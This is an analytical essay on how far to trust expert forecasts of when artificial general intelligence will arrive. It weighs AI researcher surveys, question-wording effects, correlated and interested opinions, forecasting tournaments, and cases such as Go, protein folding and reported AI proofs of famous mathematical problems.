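Survey results depend heavily on who takes part. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 123 audience members voted on how soon machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. In contrast, 21 people polled at a 2009 conference on AGI, most of whom probably expected it to come, gave even odds that a machine would do research of Nobel Prize quality by 2045. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report both polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

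Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, has the same weakness. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 answers. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a looser standard than later surveys used. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. People who had attended AGI conferences had a 65% response rate and a median of 2040, compared with 29% and 2050 for the hundred most cited living AI authors. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so it strongly influenced the overall median. The mean was 2081 because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones.

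AI Impacts reduced this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they cared about AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers took, 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts asked some of them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every *task*, would be feasible. Their combined answers gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers did not reach 50% until 2116.

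AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fullest account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

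| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondents' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 by the end of 2024. Over the same period, the median wait under Gott's rule, which is based only on how long the failure has lasted, rose from 60 years to 68. The respondents were not treating each further year without success as a reason to expect a longer wait.

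The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

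The panel's 2050 date assumes that the 80% event happens, so it should not be quoted as the date by which the panel gives AGI even odds. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the total reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The question is also about when the panel will *agree*, which could be well after AGI arrives. Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that science reaches consensus slowly because it deliberately excludes weak evidence. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists broadly agreed on the matter. Arrhenius is an example chosen with hindsight, and plenty of lone forecasters have been wrong, but a forecast of consensus should still be somewhat later than a forecast of the event.

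The choice of respondents matters as much now as it did in 2006. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its previous survey gave a median date of 2030 for machines that beat humans at every cognitive task. The organisation, which Kokotajlo runs, is best known for warning that AGI may be very near, and readers who share that concern are more likely to take its surveys.

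### Two questions, 69 years apart

An occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. In 2023 the respondents put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

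Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed four others, about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon may find full automation harder to believe than someone who has read an abstract sentence about tasks.

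Some respondents may also have misread the question. The summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), states that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told people to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both cases. Language models drafted most of that report, but people reviewed it, and if they could miss the instruction, so could a busy respondent.

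A smaller change to the question also has a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist by certain years. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

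Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual answers. Among respondents who gave probabilities, those asked about tasks typically put the chance of automating every task within twenty years at 30%, while those asked about occupations typically put the chance of automating every occupation at 2%. He found that the press and other writers had reported the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. He recommends combining the two, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073, and an 80% chance by 2103.

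The combined figure is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't show how deeply the respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski looked at the answers about occupations in 2080 and 2100 and found one large group near zero and another near 100%, so an average of 50% would describe hardly anyone's opinion.

So the surveys provide no single date to defer to, because the same researchers' answers give either 2116 or 2047, depending on the wording of the question. Under both wordings, the forecasts moved earlier in both 2023 and 2024, and the answers don't rule out AGI within the next decade. As of 2023, the researchers gave full automation about a 10% chance by 2037 when asked about occupations, and roughly 30% by 2036 when asked about tasks. Even the lower figure is as high as the most optimistic of the three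 estimates from Davidson's model with its central settings.

### Agreement that something is missing

Experts come closest to a consensus on whether today's methods are enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research, with a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This matches Bouchard's figure of about three quarters.

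This agreement about methods is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims that larger models are obviously sufficient. But it is unclear what the respondents counted as a current approach. Training LLMs on reasoning that led to correct answers was only months old as a commercial method when the survey appeared. If a system built mainly from such additions became AGI in 2032, many of the 76% could fairly say they had been right.

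Using this opinion to forecast when AGI will arrive takes further assumptions. Suppose someone defers fully to the AAAI respondents and puts the chance of scaling being insufficient at 76%, although the survey gives only the share of people who thought success unlikely, not this probability. If they think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within a decade if scaling is enough, and a 10% chance if it isn't, their overall estimate is 27%. Reducing the 10% to 2% only lowers the estimate to 21%, because about 19 percentage points come from the possibility that the majority is wrong.

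A smaller poll shows that some researchers expect AGI soon even though they think it requires a fundamental breakthrough. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the answers. AGI meant a system that could handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. In the poll, 52% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% said current methods were sufficient. Yet 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. At least 19 of the 103 must therefore have believed both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years. The sample is too small to tell us much about the field as a whole.

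Only 4% of that group thought AGI could not be built, compared with the 41% who chose "never" at Dartmouth in 2006. The groups and the wording differ, which may explain part of the change. Still, few experts who answer surveys now claim that AGI is impossible.

### Experts in AI and experts in forecasting it

Deference means adopting experts' judgement because they are experts, without assessing their reasons. Most people have to do this about most things. A patient who can't read a scan, for example, has no better option than to trust the radiologist. Deferring is harder with AGI because the experts disagree, and people who need to defer can't tell which expert is right.

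In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, assessments of their expertise (including qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can't check most of the claims in experts' arguments, so the arguments are of limited help in deciding whom to trust. Goldman thought a novice could at least notice which expert answers the other's objections and which one evades them. In their debate, Demski and Benson-Tilsen both answered at length and both changed their views slightly, so this test doesn't favour either of them. Qualifications don't show which expert to trust either. LeCun and Hinton shared a Turing Award, yet LeCun thinks LLMs are a dead end, while in 2023 Hinton guessed that general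 AI was 5 to 20 years away, "without much confidence". The award recognises skill at building neural networks, which is a different skill from predicting when someone will build AGI.

Goldman had higher hopes for track records. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens on the day the astronomer predicted. No one can yet check forecasts of AGI this way. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

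The few results that exist are biased in favour of pessimists. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. Anyone who predicted AGI by 2000 has failed, but someone who predicts it for 2100 can't fail for another 74 years unless it arrives first. Ranking forecasters by their record so far would put the person who said "never" at the top, as it would have for powered flight in November 1903, a month before the Wright brothers first flew.

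Shorter-range forecasts can be checked sooner, but they may not show who is right about when AGI will arrive. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how closely those scores relate to general intelligence.

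### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite opinions of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent his career studying its errors, while Klein, who studies how professionals decide under pressure, admired fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices are reliably connected with what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses on wards for premature babies can meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test confirmed it, because they had seen many infants and soon learned which ones were ill.

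Forecasting the date of AGI meets neither condition. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody has practised on earlier cases, and anyone who guesses 2045 will wait two decades for feedback. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same category. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound, since people can feel just as sure in an environment from which they have learned nothing.

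But they also found that the same professional can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. An AI researcher runs hundreds of experiments and learns within days or weeks whether each one worked. If she says a proposed change to the training method won't fix a model's forgetfulness, she is drawing on the kind of experience that produces skill. She has no such experience to draw on when she guesses the year someone will solve the whole problem. Deferring to her makes sense for the first judgement and much less for the second, even when she states both with the same confidence.

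Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and count the large effects of question wording as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Most of the others probably gave their first impression.

The best-known test of whether expertise helps in predicting when human-level AI will arrive is *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They analysed 95 predictions and concluded that the experts' predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that both resembled predictions that had already failed. Experts and lay people alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, which is convenient for forecasters because it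 is soon enough to be exciting but far enough away that they won't have to answer for it.

The comparison between expert and lay predictions is still cited, but it is less reliable than it seems. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, reported that mistakes in constructing and interpreting the spreadsheet had affected it. Even without those mistakes, similar predictions wouldn't prove that experts know nothing, because lay people may get their dates from experts they have read. The 95 predictions also weren't a random sample of what researchers thought.

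### Asking about the past instead

Hanson proposed getting around experts' lack of forecasting skill by asking them about work they had watched closely. From 2012, he informally asked AI researchers he met what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. About a dozen answered. Most said 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed an acceleration.

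The extrapolation is simple. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same speed, it needs another

T(1 − f)/f

years. At 10% in twenty years, that is 180 more years, and at 5% it is 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries away. His method is the best support that expert opinion has given to the argument from past failure, because it relies on what specialists had seen of slow progress and not on their guesses about dates.

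In 2023, Grace and colleagues put a similar question to a much larger group, asking respondents how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they began working in it. The same kind of extrapolation gave a median of 19 more years. This is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly, and far below the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

The two results differ by at least a factor of nine. Some of the difference is due to sampling, since Hanson's sample was tiny and consisted of people he happened to meet. But neural networks also transformed language, vision and speech between 2012 and 2023, and researchers in those areas had seen their progress speed up. In the 2023 survey, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half. If progress is accelerating, extrapolating at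 a constant speed gives too long a timeline. Hanson did ask about acceleration, but in 2012 his respondents saw little sign of the speedup that was coming.

The 19 years are probably too short for AGI, though, because they describe the median subfield. AGI has to be good at virtually everything, so it can't arrive until the slowest subfield is finished. Twenty subfields could each have a median of 19 years, and the last of them could still take sixty. Nobody knows what 10% of the way to human level means, either. In 2010, one researcher might have said that machine translation was halfway there, and another that it had barely started because no program understood what it translated.

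### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement among many experts is stronger evidence when they reached their opinions separately. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers will repeat what he says whether it is true or false, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own claim.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they form their opinions independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to say AGI is distant when it is distant as when it is near. One such opinion doubles the odds that AGI is distant. Ten independent opinions multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. If nine of the experts took their opinion from the tenth, all ten opinions together only double the odds.

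Real experts fall somewhere in between. If the errors in their forecasts all have the same variance and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (rho), then averaging n forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in the December 2024 survey would be worth about ten independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth two. A larger survey gives a more precise answer to the question of what researchers think, but beyond a certain point it says hardly any more about whether they are right.

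Researchers read the same papers, use the same models and hear the same well-known people speak, so their errors are certain to be somewhat correlated. The same is true of those who expect AGI soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes alarmed statements from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. It describes the organisations most worried about AI as a small world (Cotra and Christiano are married). It also traces much of the recent alarm to one report from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do and employs Cotra. Warnings that rely on this report add little evidence beyond it.

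Sarma and colleagues make a related mistake when they call expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power "independent" approaches, and say that the shift towards earlier dates in all three strengthens the signal. Traders in prediction markets read the surveys and the models, and the traders, survey respondents and modellers all saw ChatGPT. The shared shift is still evidence, but weaker evidence than three independent shifts would be.

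Researchers who follow another expert's view can sometimes add evidence for it. If a researcher reads LeCun's argument, tests it against her own experiments and would have rejected it had they gone differently, her agreement is some evidence that he is right. Its value depends on whether she would have disagreed if he had been wrong.

The argument from past failure is especially open to another kind of double counting. Its supporters cite seventy years without AGI and then add that experts think the problem is hard, but experts think so partly because of those same seventy years. McCarthy, for example, said in 2006 that AI had turned out to be harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

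In the earlier example of the two possible difficulties, someone who began with equal odds on a fairly easy problem and a hard one ended up 96% sure, after seventy failures, that it was hard. A colleague with the same starting point and the same information will also be 96% sure. If the two of them meet and each treats the other's opinion as fresh evidence, they will both end up 99.8% sure, and the chance they give to the problem being fairly easy will fall from 3.8% to about 0.15%, even though neither has learned anything new about the problem.

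A layman can find out what an expert adds by comparing the expert's opinion with what the record of failures alone would justify, which is 96% confidence that the problem is hard. If an expert with the same starting point is 99% sure, something besides the failures has made them more pessimistic, and a layman who trusts them should move from 96% to 99%. If the expert is only 80% sure, the rest of what they know must favour the easier possibility by a factor of about six. A layman who defers to them should then become more hopeful, even though the expert still thinks the problem is probably hard.

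The surveys allow the same comparison, although nobody knows what the respondents initially believed. Laplace's rule, which uses only the count of failed years, gives AGI even odds by 2097. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave even odds by 2042 when asked about tasks and by 2098 when asked about occupations. Their other knowledge therefore points to a much earlier date than the failures do if we use the tasks answer, but makes almost no difference if we use the occupations answer. Both dates are much earlier than 2395, the median under Davidson's central setting for calendar years. This makes it hard to use the surveys to strengthen the argument from past failure.

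### What experts know, and what they stand to gain

The natural reply is that experts know why past attempts failed and what is still missing, as well as how many years have passed without success. Sutton can explain what goes wrong when a network continues to learn, and LeCun can explain why predicting text may not teach a system to plan a movement. This knowledge is separate from the record of failure, so it deserves its own weight, and a layman who can't evaluate it has good reason to accept it from people who can.

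Knowing the technical obstacles can show, as with fusion, that success won't come next year. It helps less over twenty years, because the outcome depends on methods that no one has invented. Rutherford understood the obstacles to nuclear power better than anybody, yet he didn't foresee it. The surveys suggest much the same, since people who know the obstacles equally well give very different dates. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree about timelines. If the technical details settled the date, their estimates should be closer together.

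People outside the companies may also lack the most relevant details. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading laboratories, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds its sample. Those researchers see new models months before anyone else and are much more optimistic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

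Their experience explains some of this difference. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other adults. But people who believe that AI will soon be very powerful are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and many employees of AI companies own shares that would gain from that belief. The survey can't separate what they have learned from what they already believed or would like to be true.

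Goldman's test for bias is how likely experts would be to say the same thing if it were false, and it doesn't require ignoring interested experts. A listener might start by giving AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If a company's leaders would announce that it was near in 90% of the cases where it was and 80% of the cases where it wasn't, their announcement should raise the estimate only to 22%. A disinterested scientist who would say so in 60% of the cases where it was near and 20% of the cases where it wasn't should raise it to 43%. The leaders may know more, but their announcement is weaker evidence because they would be almost as likely to make it if AGI weren't near.

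Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. His company raises money from investors who find that plausible, which is a reason to discount the prediction but not to dismiss it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months and judged that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

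Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's new laboratory will be worth more if LLMs disappoint, and Sutton has his own design to promote. An academic who can't afford to train a large model has some reason to hope that large models are not the way to reach general intelligence. These motives don't prove that anyone is wrong, but it would be unfair to test only one side for bias.

Independent examination would help more than guessing at motives, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. This is difficult when the companies own the evidence. For the report that caused so much alarm in November 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted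 the most important data, saying competitors could use it, and METR has access only at the company's discretion. Readers who accept the estimate have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

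## Problems that experts found hard and what became of them

People who can't judge the experts' evidence can still check what happened to particular problems. Computers have solved several of the most famous problems that experts said were out of reach a decade or two ago, often much sooner than specialists expected. Some are still open, but we would expect most of them to be if problems that able people can't solve usually stayed unsolved for a long time.

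### Go, proteins and the Olympiad

The first program to play a complete game of Go dates from 1968, and for decades such programs lost to ordinary amateurs. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead. In 1997, soon after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut guessed that doing the same in Go might take another hundred years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. Less than two years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined a search method that Coulom had helped to develop with neural networks that learned to judge positions, first from human games and then from games against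 themselves.

AlphaGo could only play Go, and even superhuman Go programs turned out to have weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a later program that normally beats any human. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction. Another computer program had found this tactic, which a competent human opponent would have noticed.

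Biologists had wanted to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence since at least 1972, when Christian Anfinsen argued in his Nobel lecture that the sequence determines the shape. From 1994 they held a contest every two years in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. The best scores on the hardest proteins stayed at around 40 out of 100 for about a decade, until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. Its successor reached 87 in 2020. Janet Thornton, a leading structural biologist, said she had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, so its success depended on data gathered while attempts at prediction were falling short. It did not explain how proteins fold, and drug companies still have to run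 clinical trials.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, became a target for AI researchers in 2019. In 2022 Paul Christiano gave an AI system an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about fast progress, gave it at least 16%. A DeepMind system missed gold by one point in 2024. In July 2025 systems from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, although neither solved the sixth and hardest problem.

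Researchers then needed harder tests. One is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. That test used a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch had issued in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because a model got no credit for a right answer if the original answer key was wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 keys had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, so errors in the test can't explain most of the rise.

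### Famous open problems

The answers to those tests were already known. Open mathematical problems are a more direct check on the argument from past failure, because every mathematician who tried them had failed.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 the first solution by an LLM to a fairly famous open problem. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

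On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved a much bigger problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of them in 2000, when the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers". This one concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for instance by reaching an infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can and describes the question as roughly 90 years old. The Week's *Proof* reports that 10,000 AI agents produced the answer in 88 hours.

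Mathematicians had not fully accepted the claim by the start of December. OpenAI published its proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean version doesn't match the paper. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, because Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

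Credit is also disputed. Scientific American describes earlier groundwork by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suspects that OpenAI benefited from his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof of a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

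That same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

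Researchers trust this proof of the Riemann hypothesis more than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean's mathematical library, certifies that the proof is correct. Nobody yet understands all of it, including Alpöge. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, after which, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Globes also reports that, in early December, the Clay Institute had not yet decided whether he qualifies for the prize.

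Of the six Millennium problems open at the start of 2026, one has almost certainly been settled this year and a second probably has. Judging by the historical rate at which mathematicians settled conjectures, this was very unlikely. AI Impacts' curve implies that each conjecture has about a 1 in 169 chance of being settled in any given year. At that rate, the chance of settling at least one of the six during 2026 was about 3.5%, and the chance of settling two or more was about 1 in 1,900. That calculation treats the problems as independent, but a new method that works on one may work on others too.

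A third Millennium problem suggests that some of these questions stayed open mainly because few people worked on them. The first of its two parts is to prove that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically sound. OpenAI announced a proof in October, and a committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He sees no such foundation for the second part, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

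A list of famous successes doesn't show how often AI fails. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 mathematical problems and published 372 groups of results in October, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That is about one group for every eleven problems, but it is only a rough success rate because some groups may cover several problems and some report progress instead of a solution. Still, the model evidently made no publishable progress on most of the problems. P versus NP, one of Brooks's slow problems, is still open after 55 years.

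### Cars and radiologists

Self-driving cars, by contrast, have taken longer than expected. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none finished. Five finished the following year, and in 2007 several drove through a mock town among other traffic. By the mid-2010s many companies were promising driverless cars for everyone within about five years. But in the last quarter of 2024, cars without human drivers provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips.

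Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but forecasters expected them to become reliable sooner and spread faster than they did. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland predicts that driverless cars will provide 2.2% of ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median forecast from the institute's panel of experts was 7.3% for 2027. Mayland suspects that he gives more weight than the panel does to obstacles outside the software, such as building enough cars and satisfying regulators in one city after another.

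Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiology failed for similar reasons. He predicted that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and both deadlines have passed. Programs can detect many conditions in scans, and American regulators have approved hundreds of these programs, but most look for only one or a few conditions. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which ones a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

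AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks well-known predictions, marks his prediction as missed. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate applies to people who make bold public claims and is little evidence about forecasters in general.

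### The forecasters' record

Forecasting tournaments give a fairer record, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and count every question. Forecasters in them have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, but have more often overestimated than underestimated how quickly the wider world would change.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the answers. The next table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on the AI tests.

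| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the specialists gave the four outcomes together about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That ratio overstates how much better the specialists' forecasts were, because all four surprises came from the same rapid improvement in LLMs. If the four count as one surprise, the ratio is about three.

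The same forecasters were far too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate every new technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. People who argue from past failure rely on much the same rule when they expect an unsolved problem to stay unsolved. The rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The AI tests were the exception, because their scores rose quickly.

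Open Philanthropy paid for a separate tournament on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters gave a range of possible values with a probability for each, so he could check where the true value fell in that range. If forecasts are unbiased, the true value should fall equally often in each of ten equally probable parts of the range, and over all the questions together it did. But the forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated the growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

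The two errors cancelled out in the total, so asking whether people are too optimistic about "AI" in general can be misleading. Prieto also doubts that all the questions measured AI progress. Some were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and others were about the number of new papers in a six-month period, which may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

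The most balanced record comes from a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about AI in 2025. Most of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 or soon after. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
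| SWE-Bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents predicted the scores on two of the five tests almost exactly. They expected slower progress than occurred on two others, and faster progress than occurred on the fifth. OpenAI's o3 helped them, because it raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 72% around the time of the survey.

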